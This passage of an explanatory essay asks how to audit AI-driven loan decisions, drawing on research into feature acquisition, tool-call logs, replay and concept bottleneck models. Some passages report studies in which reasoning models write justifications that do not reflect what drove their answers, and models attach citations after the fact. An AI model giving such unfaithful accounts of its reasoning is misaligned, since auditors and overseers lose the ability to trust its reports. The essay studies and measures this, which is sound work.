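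Another approach is to train a model to write down its probabilities before each question. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a conventional program that calculates these probabilities. The model's success rate at working out hidden logic circuits rose from 0% to 93%. But a version trained to write only the questions reached 92%, so on this task the written probabilities can't have affected the choice of questions much. They helped substantially on tasks where the final answer took more calculation. The skill didn't transfer to a type of task missing from the training data.

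Perets, Vainberg and colleagues (2026) keep more of the process readable in *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation*. Before any patient arrives, a language model fills in a table of how each measurement differs between patients with and without a condition, and how pairs of measurements vary together. A conventional algorithm then uses the table to choose measurements, and experts can read and correct every number in it.

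Informative queries lead a predictor more quickly to the answer its own model implies, which doesn't help when the model is wrong. Perets and colleagues tested the method on 167 colon biopsies, each with 216 gene measurements. With the simplest scoring rule and 50 measurements taken in random order, its predictions matched the answer the same table gives with all 216 measurements 71% of the time. Choosing informative measurements raised that agreement by 22.5 points. However, it lowered accuracy against labels assigned by clinical experts, which was 73% with random order, by about 7 points. Two other scoring rules did become more accurate with informed choices, but were still less accurate than the simplest rule.

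### When queries cost money

Some queries are free, while others require a fee, a blood test or an hour of someone's time. Research on which inputs to obtain for each case is called active feature acquisition. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) lists work on cost-sensitive decision trees going back to 1989.

A simple approach is to divide each query's information by its price. If A costs $8 and B costs $1, A provides 0.07 bits per dollar and B provides 0.12, so the lender would buy B first. But B leaves the lender only 70% sure, so it will probably buy A as well. A's answer outweighs B's whenever they conflict, so the dollar spent on B would then be wasted.

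Greedy selection can also miss a query that is useful only because it shows where to look next. Suppose an applicant's main account is at one of five banks, and the choice of bank has zero mutual information with default. A greedy algorithm may then search the banks one at a time instead of first asking which one holds the account. *AFABench* (2025) includes an artificial dataset of this kind, in which the greedy strategy tests blocks of features one by one although a single feature identifies the relevant block.

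Planning ahead can avoid this, but it is harder to learn. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) states that methods based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) are difficult to train. On one dataset in *BRiG-AFA* (2026), a look-ahead method was less accurate than a greedy one with budgets of two or four queries, but more accurate with eight or 16. Planning also complicates the explanation, because the reason for asking about the bank depends on later questions that the lender may never ask.

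### Different questions for different applicants

A lender that chooses queries case by case will ask some people more questions than others. Suppose it stops asking once it is 95% sure of the outcome, and 3% of applicants default in one district, compared with 50% in another. It accepts everyone in the first district without a query, because it is already 97% sure that they will repay. In the second district, it asks everyone both A and B.

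The lender applies the same stopping rule to everyone, but its error rates differ greatly between the two districts. In the first, it accepts everyone, including people who would default. In the second, it refuses 10% of the people who would repay and accepts 10% of those who would default, because A is wrong 10% of the time and B can't overrule it.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes choosing queries to reduce such differences, for example by collecting more information about a group until its error rates match another's. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that an extra feature makes a group's outcomes easier to tell apart exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. It also acknowledges that the extra questions may be an unfair burden. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy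 Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects more strongly that this approach treats data collection as neutral, even though it means gathering more data about groups already under surveillance.

That objection is weaker when a question could save an applicant from a wrong refusal, particularly if answering is voluntary, and stronger when the answers can only hurt the applicant or the lender keeps them for other purposes.

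*DADI* (2019) trains the choice of queries and the decision to stop together, with fairness as part of the objective. This could reduce the gap between the districts, but a learned policy would replace a threshold that anyone can read.

Asking applicants different questions also makes individual decisions harder to contest. A refused applicant may want to know whether a different answer to A would have changed the decision. If that answer would have led to a question the lender never asked, nobody can say what the decision would have been.

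The lender can deal with part of this problem by asking a random sample of applicants every question. An auditor can then replay the adaptive procedure on the stored answers, count how often the full set would have changed the decision, and compare the results across districts. The lender should repeat the test whenever it changes the model that picks the questions. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, examined how 11 language models value the same pieces of information, and how their preferences affect whether they explore many topics or pursue a few in depth. Two lenders with the same questions and stopping rule could therefore question the same applicant differently if they use different language models.

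## What does a log of tool calls explain when a language model decides?

A language model can choose the queries and also draw the conclusion. OpenAI's o4-mini does both in *Query, Don't Train*, Stoisser and colleagues' system for predicting whether patients with type 2 diabetes will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The model is not trained on the hospital's records, so it starts with only the patient's measurements and a description of the database.

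To protect privacy, a query may return only figures that combine data from at least two patients, and a second language model checks each query against a list of rules before the database runs it. An auditor would want to see the blocked queries too, because a blocked query may lead the model to choose a different comparison group.

The system scored 0.70 on *F*₁, which gives precision and recall equal weight. TabPFN scored 0.69 and XGBoost 0.66, but the scores varied by about 0.05 between test samples, so the three are effectively tied. Without the database, o4-mini scored 0.52. The query results improved its predictions overall, but these scores don't show what any single prediction depended on.

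Stoisser and colleagues call the predictions interpretable because the model shows its reasoning, people can trace and check the SQL, and the final query results reflect the confidence of the prediction. They illustrate this with a sample run but don't test whether the reasoning is faithful.

### What the log records

Suppose the lender adopts a similar system, and it refuses an applicant after these four queries:

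| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| This applicant's missed payments in the past 12 months | 1 |
| Default rate of past borrowers with one missed payment | 14% of 2,310 |
| The same, with credit scores from 620 to 660 | 22% of 410 |
| The same, and a change of job in the past year | 45% of 29 |

If ordinary software writes the log and the model can't edit it, the log shows which queries the model ran, in what order, and what each one returned. An auditor can check the SQL for mistakes and rerun it on the ledger's stored history. The auditor can also conclude that the model didn't read this applicant's court record if the log contains no query for court records and nobody put them in the model's instructions.

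But the log doesn't list everything that could have affected the decision. A language model's decision can also depend on general associations learned in training, perhaps about the applicant's occupation, and no query fetches those. Two applicants with the same query results could therefore get different predictions, which can't happen with RelAgent.

The log also does not show why the model kept narrowing the group, or whether it would have refused the applicant after the third query. It contains no threshold, so nobody can tell whether 22% would have been too high.

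The default rates are also a poor measure of confidence. All three describe groups that include this applicant, and the model chose which one to stop at. With only 29 borrowers in the last group, its true default rate could plausibly be below 30% or above 60%.

The model's written reasoning might fill these gaps, for example by including the recent change of job as a reason to doubt repayment. Experiments are needed to test whether that reason actually affected the decision.

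### Does the stated reasoning match what drove the answer?

The usual experiment plants a hint in a question, such as a remark that the answer is C. If the hint makes the model switch to C, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before answering, acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time.

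Other results are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, although the test used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. But it also cites 2026 work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

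These findings suggest that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy for a long calculation than for a judgement the model could make at once. The lender's log contains both kinds of step. The model can't get the 22% figure without running the query, but it could immediately decide that 22% is too risky and write a justification afterwards.

Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexplained behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In their system, CHIVE, one language model investigates another. The investigator finds odd behaviour, edits the prompt to test possible causes, and collects 30 new responses to each version.

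In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 explanations of the code. The input names caused most of these mistakes. When the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, which doesn't change what the code does, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Most of the CHIVE experiments used models without visible reasoning. When Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning, which was sometimes unfaithful.

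They also tested whether looking inside the model helps a second language model predict if a given edit would change the first model's behaviour. The second model made its predictions with or without one of three tools that translate the first model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never stated that one caused the other.

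Internal signals may be more useful for the narrower question of whether a model is about to skip a tool call it needs. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, point out that logs show a tool call only after the model has made it, and can't show that the model left out a call it needed. They train simple classifiers on a model's internal state to predict, before each step, whether the task needs a tool and how risky the next call is. These classifiers might warn the lender that the model is about to decide without checking the ledger.

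To see which internal features matter, they switch off the most important ones and check whether the classifier's output changes. They acknowledge that this shows what the monitor relies on but doesn't establish what causes the model to call a tool.

### Were the cited sources used?

Many systems retrieve documents instead of database rows (retrieval-augmented generation) and cite one after each statement. A citation can be correct and still unfaithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model might answer from memory and then attach a document that happens to support the answer.

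Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations change. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for it, and ran the model again. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

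Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, moved its citation to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers did no better overall, and one did slightly worse. Their training rewarded correct answers regardless of what the models cited.

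Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful", but their pooled counts give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. The experiment also doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are wrong, since the model may well have used the Ledger article the first time. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent explanation too. After the change, the cartoon passage contains those words, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. They haven't checked by hand how often this applies.

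An auditor can remove documents and check whether the answer changes, rather than trusting citations. *RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns such tests into rules of the form "whenever the model receives documents 2 and 4, its answer has property *P*". The user defines *P*, such as "contains a phone number" or "contradicts the clinical evidence". A rule is minimal if no smaller set of documents would be enough.

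*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, explains the search. The software starts with all the documents and works down to smaller sets. A set qualifies only if the answer has property *P* for that set and for every larger set containing it. If a set fails, all of its subsets fail too, so the software can skip them.

In the paper's example, a medical chatbot receives five documents about long COVID and wrongly plays down a treatment. The only minimal rule for this error requires both documents 2 and 4, so testing each document on its own would have missed the problem.

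These rules resemble why-provenance, except that RUBEN has to find the sufficient sets by experiment instead of deriving them from a query. The number of model calls grows quickly as documents are added. Ten documents form 1,024 combinations, and finding the rules took about 500 model calls per question on average in one test. The paper treats ten documents as the practical limit.

The lender could apply the same method to its log, since four query results form only 16 combinations. If the model refuses the applicant in every combination that includes the last result, that result was sufficient for the refusal. If it refuses even with no results, the queries weren't needed for the refusal, however relevant they look. The rules still wouldn't explain why a result led to refusal, and they cover only the results that the model retrieved.

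### Finding where a run went wrong

Multi-step agents can fail at any step. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared feature attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, with diagnosis from traces.

The first part of the study used ordinary classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. Chaduvula and colleagues altered the inputs slightly and measured whether the ranking of words by importance stayed the same, using Spearman's *ρ*, which is 1 for identical rankings. The *ρ* was 0.86 for logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. A stable ranking isn't necessarily faithful, since a method that always put the same irrelevant word first would also score well.

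The second part used traces from two agents. One ran on o4-mini and handled 50 airline customer-service tasks. The other ran on GPT-4.1 and attempted 33 tasks on the web. GPT-5 checked each run for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the current state of the task, without being told whether the run had succeeded.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 found inconsistent state tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% for the others.

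These figures depend on few runs. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. If GPT-5 had marked the fault in two fewer failed runs and two more successful ones, the ratio would have been 1.6. The paper also reports 22 failures and 28 successes for the same tasks, which doesn't match these totals. On the web tasks, the fault was slightly less common in failures than in successes, but only two runs succeeded, so that comparison means almost nothing.

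Chaduvula and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict success from GPT-5's six labels and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the faults by overall importance but couldn't show where a particular run had gone wrong. This limitation was almost guaranteed, because six yes-or-no labels contain no information about individual steps. Traces are worth keeping because they include that information. But a fault in a failed run isn't necessarily the cause of the failure, and Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly finds correlations.

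Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, give a language model less freedom. Their method breaks the user's goal into separate requirements, such as "find the number of missed payments". At each step, a language model looks for two things:

- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the trace contains evidence that settles it, either in the agent's own statements or in a tool's output

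The language model has to point to the part of the trace that supports each finding, and ordinary software discards findings without a valid pointer. If the lender's agent moves on to a verdict although no query has returned the number of missed payments, the software labels the requirement for that number "ungrounded" in the report.

Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. A person wrote reference reports for 32 of them. The method's reports matched 82% of the reference entries, while reports that the same language model filled in all at once matched 6%. One wrong detail made a whole entry count as wrong, and three-quarters of the one-step reports scored zero, so the gap partly reflects how hard it is to complete a long form in one step.

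The plain-language explanations are a fairer comparison. Human raters judged that 46% of the explanations the language model wrote directly from the trace were unfaithful to it, compared with none of the explanations based on the structured reports.

The study also gives a reason for caution about using language models as judges, since its language-model judge approved 83% of the direct explanations, while people rated 22% satisfactory overall. That judge wasn't GPT-5, so the result doesn't apply directly to Chaduvula and colleagues' labels, but those labels also need to be checked against human ones.

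Even a perfect report on a trace covers only what the trace contains. For example, "treats the requirement as settled" describes the agent's next action, but the agent may have taken that action for some other reason.

### Replaying a decision

Replay means running a decision again from its records. Rerunning the SQL queries checks only the data they returned. To check the decision, an auditor has to give the model the logged instructions and results and see whether it refuses the applicant again.

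The SQL should return the same figures every time, but the model may not give the same answer. Language models usually pick each word at random, weighted by its estimated probability. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word.

Even then, outputs can differ because computers round the results of their arithmetic. The order in which they add numbers can change the last digits, and that order can depend on what else the server is processing. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. Every later word depends on that one, and the next query may too.

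*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured 95% reproducibility for a language model at temperature zero. If each step of a ten-step run independently came out the same 95% of the time, the whole run would match only about 60% of the time. The provider may also update or withdraw the model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the decision.

A single replay therefore proves little. The auditor should repeat the decision perhaps 100 times on the logged results and report how often the model refuses the applicant. If it refuses 98 times, the decision was stable, but if it refuses only 55 times, the outcome was mostly chance and no explanation of the refusal can be very convincing.

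An auditor learns more from replay by editing the records first, as CHIVE does with prompts. Changing the last result from 45% to 25% shows whether that figure affected the decision. Deleting the applicant's occupation from the instructions shows whether the model relied on it without mentioning it.

Changing an early result is harder. The model may respond by running a new query, whose result isn't in the log. To get that result, the auditor needs the ledger as it stood on the day of the decision.

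### Using the model only to write the program

The lender could avoid most of these problems by removing the language model before it makes any decisions, as RelAgent does. In Trooskens and colleagues' version, called compiled AI, a person describes a business process in a structured file. A language model then writes short functions, typically 20 to 50 lines long, that fit into tested templates. Checks test whether the code is secure, has valid syntax, runs successfully and produces accurate output. If the code fails, the system sends the errors back to the language model to try again. Once the code passes, it runs as ordinary software.

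Trooskens and colleagues first tested this method on 400 function-calling tasks, where the system has to pick the right function and fill in its inputs. The system completed 384 of them, or 96%, without calling a language model at run time. All 16 failures showed up before deployment, and the programs that passed gave the same output every time. Writing the code used about 9,600 tokens, while calling the language model directly used 552 per request, so the method uses fewer tokens after about 17 requests.

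The perfect record after deployment depends on the accuracy check, which compares outputs with known correct answers. Without good test cases, a lender could deploy code that runs reliably but gives wrong results.

Documents are harder. On 5,680 invoices, fixed text-matching rules extracted only 20.3% of key fields correctly. A second version kept the fixed program but let it call a language model to read each field, with the instructions, output format and conditions for the call set in advance. It extracted 80.0% of key fields correctly, the same as a language model handling the whole task, and was more accurate on individual line items (80.4% against 74.5%).

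In the paper's example of a medical insurance decision, a language model reads the patient's notes and fills in four values, including body mass index (BMI) and whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. Fixed code then approves the drug if the patient has diabetes, or if their BMI is at least 30 and the insurer's required initial treatments have failed. Otherwise, it denies the request. If the patient's blood sugar reading is implausible, the code sends the case to a person.

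Anyone can read that rule and replay it exactly, but the four values can still be wrong. The audit step in the example code stores only the decision and the version of the logic, not the four values an auditor would need.

A related way to protect the privacy of records is to give a language model a description of a dataset instead of the data, as Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) do in *Metadata-Driven AI*. Their example dataset has 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, and the description is about 300 times smaller. The language model writes a program that finds the five species causing the most damage. The user's own computer runs the program and keeps it for next year's file.

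Stoisser and colleagues' model also works without individual past records, but it doesn't produce a reusable program. The saved program checks that the columns it needs are present, but it can miss an unannounced change in the data, such as costs now being reported in thousands of dollars.

Both designs lose flexibility because someone has to specify the process in advance and the program can't create a new query for an unusual case. If an applicant's income comes from a farm abroad, a language model might look up exchange rates and harvest dates. A fixed program would apply the wrong rule or, if its developers planned for such cases, pass the application to a loan officer.

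Trooskens and colleagues recommend fixed code for predictable processes, fixed code with limited model calls where a step requires reading, and agents only where the process has to be worked out along the way. Most loan applications follow a predictable process. The lender could have a language model study the unusual ones and propose new rules, and staff would review and test those rules before applying them to anyone.

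## What remains of a readable rule when its inputs come from an opaque model?

A fixed rule sometimes needs a fact that exists only in a document. Suppose the lender adds a condition and now refuses anyone with two or more missed payments, a credit score below 600, or irregular income. The ledger has no column for regular income, so a language model reads six months of the applicant's bank statements and answers yes or no to "is income regular?"

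Anyone can still read the rule and replay it on the logged answer. But the rule doesn't show how the model treats a nurse whose shifts vary, or a student whose parents send money on the first of every month. The SQL query for missed payments has a defined meaning, so two auditors who run it on the same data get the same count. The income question has only a readable name. To give it a verified meaning, the lender would have to write down what counts as regular and test whether the model's answers match. The credit agency's score has a similar weakness, but for the income question the lender at least holds the documents.

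### Concept bottleneck models

Much of the evidence about such inputs comes from image recognition. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that first predict named concepts and then predict the outcome from those concepts alone:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), then *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

In one of their tasks, *x* is a knee x-ray, *ĉ* is a list of ten predicted concepts such as bone spurs, and *ŷ* is the severity of arthritis. The first stage, *g*, is a deep network, and *f* can be as simple as a weighted sum. In the lender's system, the language model is *g* and the rule is *f*.

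Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

- Independent training fits *f* to the true concepts, as people labelled them.
- Sequential training fits *g* first, then fits *f* to the concepts that *g* predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error in the outcome plus *λ* times the error in the concepts.

On the x-rays, all three did about as well as an ordinary network. The second task was to identify 200 species of birds from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The joint model got 19.9% of the birds wrong and the independent model 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

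The bottleneck also lets people correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct the model's value for bone spurs, and the prediction updates. In a simulation, replacing two predicted concepts with radiologists' values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale of 0 to 3. But when training gave the concepts too little weight, replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. That model's second stage must have been using something other than what the concepts' names described.

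### How extra information leaks through a concept

A concept's score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem researchers call leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so correct yes-or-no answers can't distinguish them. But the first stage might score a cat 0.92 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and a dog 0.90 for fur and 0.92 for tail. The scores correctly indicate that both animals have fur and a tail, but the second stage can identify the animal by checking which score is higher, which has nothing to do with either feature.

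*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

*H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

where *y* is the outcome, *c* is the yes-or-no version of the concepts, *ĉ* is the scores and *H* is entropy. If cats and dogs are equally common, the yes-or-no answers leave one bit of uncertainty. The scores remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the x-ray data to train models that could pass only one of the ten concepts to the second stage. For the last concept on the list, the prediction error was 0.80 with the radiologists' true values and 0.44 with a jointly trained model's own scores, almost as low as with all ten scores (0.42). The model's scores for that concept must therefore have carried information beyond what the concept's name implied.

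Joint training encourages leakage because the first stage learns to help predict the outcome. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage also happens without joint training. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to predict from those scores whether each digit was odd or even. The dataset contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answers were always "no" and would allow only 50% accuracy. The second network reached 69%. The scores depend on how far each digit is from the concept's boundary, so they also encode something about the digit's shape, which helps to predict whether it is odd.

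The lender's language model is similar, since nobody trained it on the lender's loans. If the lender uses the model's probability of "yes" and fits cut-offs to past defaults, the fitting procedure will use any differences in that probability that predict default. The difference between 0.64 and 0.71 might reflect the applicant's occupation or even the layout of their bank's statements.

### Hard answers and their cost

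The obvious fix is to pass on only a "yes" or "no" (a hard concept) instead of a soft score. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs of each kind on three collections of photographs. The table shows the share of images classified correctly.

| | Birds (CUB) | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Soft concepts | 70–74% | 71–75% | 80–83% |
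| Black box | 73% | 77% | 89% |

The hard models leaked almost nothing, but they were nearly useless on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes and only 40 concepts, all visible parts of objects. Even the true yes-or-no answers support only about 12% accuracy. The soft models must therefore get most of their accuracy from information that the concept names don't cover. They also predicted 98% to 99% of the concepts correctly, so an auditor who only compared the predicted concepts with human labels would have found almost no errors.

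On the bird photographs, hard concepts reduce accuracy little or not at all, because the attributes are detailed enough to identify the species. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether the list of concepts is complete. Havasi and colleagues identified a second cause. Most models predict each concept separately and may give one animal both fur and scales. Letting each prediction depend on the earlier ones raised the accuracy of a hard model on birds from 79.5% to 81.7%, compared with 82.7% for the best leaky model. The change slowed training, with each pass taking about six times as long on a set of hospital records.

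Hard yes-or-no answers can still leak information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts captured more about the digits than they expected. A single answer carries at most one bit, so the lender's income question can't pass much hidden information to the rule. But twenty answers have more than a million possible combinations, and a model fitted to them could recognise patterns that no single question describes.

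A hard answer can also measure the wrong thing from the start. If the language model outputs "yes" whenever it recognises a large employer's name, the lender gets a clear yes-or-no input that actually reflects the employer.

### Language models that turn text into features

Several methods use language models to make text usable by trees, rules and linear models. They differ in whether they still use the language model after training.

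*Explaining text data by bridging interpretable models and LLMs* describes a family of models called Aug-imodels, including Aug-Tree, which builds a decision tree that splits on key phrases and uses a language model to expand each phrase into a list of related ones. A lender could save a list such as "salary, wages, payroll" and from then on search the statements for those words with ordinary software. An auditor could read the whole list and rerun the search exactly.

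Question-based embeddings still need the language model when the predictor runs. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) uses a language model to write yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the text use a metaphor or figurative language?", and to answer them for each text. The answers become the input features of a conventional model. LLM-Symbolic Programs similarly combine natural-language instructions to a language model into a decision rule. In both cases a reader can understand each question or instruction but has to trust the language model's answers.

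In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2025) at the Prague University of Economics and Business tested this approach on several kinds of text. Their earlier attempt to predict citations of coronavirus papers from individual words had produced 465 rules, with separate patterns for "camel" and "dromedary". They therefore had a language model rate each abstract on qualities such as rigour and novelty. In a more automated version, GPT-4o proposed about 20 features based on 40 sample rows, and a smaller model filled in the values.

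| Accuracy | Language-model features | Word frequencies | Naive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of coronavirus papers | 59.7% | 62.5% | 50.2% |
| Expert grades of Czech research | 35.5% | 34.3% | 18.0% |
| Topics of bank customers' queries | 59% | 77% | 1% |
| Hate speech | 65% | 87% | 87% |
| Types of food hazard | 93% | 91% | 37% |

The new features did slightly better than word frequencies on two tasks and much worse on two others, although they improved recall for hate speech from 39% to 52%. SciBERT, a black-box language model for scientific text, scored 62.5% on citations and 40.8% on grades. Combining the new features with word frequencies beat SciBERT on citations, but it also brought back the long list of words.

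Balek and colleagues also asked 41 people to rate 100 of the automatically proposed features. The average rating for relevance was 3.42 out of 5, and only four features were clearly irrelevant. The ratings support the choice of features, but they don't test whether the language model applied them correctly. For example, one of the group's rules links an increase in rigour from medium to high with better evaluations of chemistry papers. If the language model rates papers as more rigorous because their English is fluent, a chemist who follows the rule by improving the experiments may not get a better evaluation.

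### How errors add up

Suppose the lender's rule uses three answers from a language model, and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. Accuracy can be lower when the model reads documents. Trooskens and colleagues measured 80% on invoices, and at that rate, under the same independence assumption, all three answers would be right 51% of the time.

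Errors are rarely independent, but with three answers this can only slightly lower the share of applicants whose answers are all right. That share is 85% if no two errors fall on the same applicant, and 95% if all the errors fall on the same applicants. Errors can cluster strongly, as they do in the bird data. In Koh and colleagues' independent model, the average error per attribute was 3.4%, so if errors were independent, all 112 attributes would be right for about 2% of photographs. When Havasi and colleagues rebuilt this kind of model, all 112 were right for 48%. Every bird of a species has the same labels in this dataset, so a network that recognises the species tends to get all the attributes right.

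When errors cluster in the same cases, a larger share of cases has none, but the harm falls on fewer people. If the language model often misreads freelancers' statements, the same people will get wrong answers to several questions, and probably will again when they reapply.

The harm from a wrong answer depends on the rule. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with at least one unfavourable answer out of three. If errors are independent, an applicant who deserves three favourable answers has a 14% chance of being wrongly refused, because any single error is enough. An applicant with two real problems has only a 0.2% chance of being approved, because the model would have to miss both. The lender can work this out before using the rule because the rule is readable, which would be much harder with a black box.

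The lender could also ask the language model a narrower question, such as whether each month's statement contains a wage payment, and use ordinary code to count the months. This requires more answers, but the rule can tolerate some errors. If each monthly answer is independently right 99% of the time, someone who received wages in all 12 months has an 89% chance of getting 12 correct answers. A rule that requires wages in at least ten months would classify that person's income as regular more than 99.9% of the time.

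### Is partial readability worth having?

The best argument for the lender's design is that people can check each answer against its document. A refused applicant who sees "income: irregular" can point to six monthly payments from the same employer. A loan officer can then correct the answer and rerun the rule, and neither of them needs to understand the language model. If a single network had read the statements and refused the loan directly, the applicant would have no intermediate answer to dispute.

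*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) goes further and argues that some leakage is acceptable, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. In one experiment, a model limited to 22 of the bird attributes identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A second model also had 500 unnamed values that could carry any useful information, much like the unknown part of Steerling-8B. It identified 73.3% correctly and predicted the named concepts almost as well as the first model.

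Espinosa Zarlenga kept the second model correctable by adding a training penalty for wrong predictions made after all the named concepts had been set to their true values. This encourages the model to use the named concepts for whatever they can explain and the unnamed values for the rest. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same as in the non-leaky model, compared with 4.5 between two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points.

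That overlap is reassuring about how the model uses the named concepts, but 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The jump in accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3% suggests that the unnamed values decided the species in at least a quarter of the photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts also gives only a partial explanation, and predicts less accurately. This argument is good for identifying birds but weaker for refusing loans, because an applicant may have been refused on the basis of the unnamed values and can't dispute them.

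Even without leakage, correction protects fewer people than it seems to. Applicants have a reason to challenge a false "irregular" but not a false "regular", so the lender will hear mostly about false "irregular" answers. Checking an answer may also mean reading all six months of statements, which is the work the lender wanted to avoid. And if nobody has defined "regular", the applicant and the loan officer can read the same statements and still disagree. Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections avoided these difficulties because they took the true values from existing labels.

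A yes-or-no answer with a written definition seems worth including in an otherwise readable rule, provided the lender tests it.

### Testing an opaque input

The first test compares the model's answers with people's. Two loan officers could apply the written definition to the same 400 sets of statements without seeing each other's answers or the model's. If they often disagree, the definition needs revising before anyone can judge the model. Suppose they settle on a reference answer for every case and the model gets 20 wrong. Its error rate is 5%, plus or minus about two percentage points. But if 12 of those errors are among the 40 freelancers in the sample, the error rate for freelancers is 30%.

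The lender should also count false positives and false negatives separately. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 applicants have irregular income, and the model correctly labels 95% of them and 95% of the other applicants. It will correctly label 38 people "irregular" and wrongly label another 48, so more than half of the people with that label don't have irregular income.

A model can give the right answers on ordinary cases while relying on the wrong evidence. Alshami and colleagues report a test with artificial bird images in which one attribute differs from what is normal for the species. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, although most of them were about 96% accurate on attributes in ordinary photographs. They seem to have memorised which attributes go with which species. A language model could likewise answer that a nurse has regular income because nurses usually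 do, even though this nurse's pay stopped in March.

The lender can check for this by editing real statements. Deleting three salary payments should change the answer. Changing the employer's name or the layout should not, nor should rewording the question without changing its definition. The lender should also repeat the same request, since Trooskens and colleagues cite research in which language models' accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs even at temperature zero.

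Other tests look for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training cases and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the outcome, so a model that relies only on their meaning should do no better than chance. The lender can't retrain a commercial language model this way, but it can adapt a test from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). That test fits one simple model to the true concepts and another to the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the outcome, and compares how well they predict it. If the language model's scores predict default much better than the loan officers' answers to the same question, the scores contain information beyond the answer to that question.

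A low leakage score is not enough to show that a predictor uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had almost no leakage, but only because it predicted the outcome directly from the image instead of from its concepts. Auditors should also replace the model's answers with the correct ones and check that the final decisions change as the rule requires and become more accurate.

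These results apply only to the version of the language model, the wording and the kinds of documents that the lender tested. The lender should log all three with every answer, along with the statements, and repeat the tests before changing any of them. Staff should also check a random sample of live answers every month, including answers about applicants the lender accepted, because those applicants won't report a mistake in their favour.

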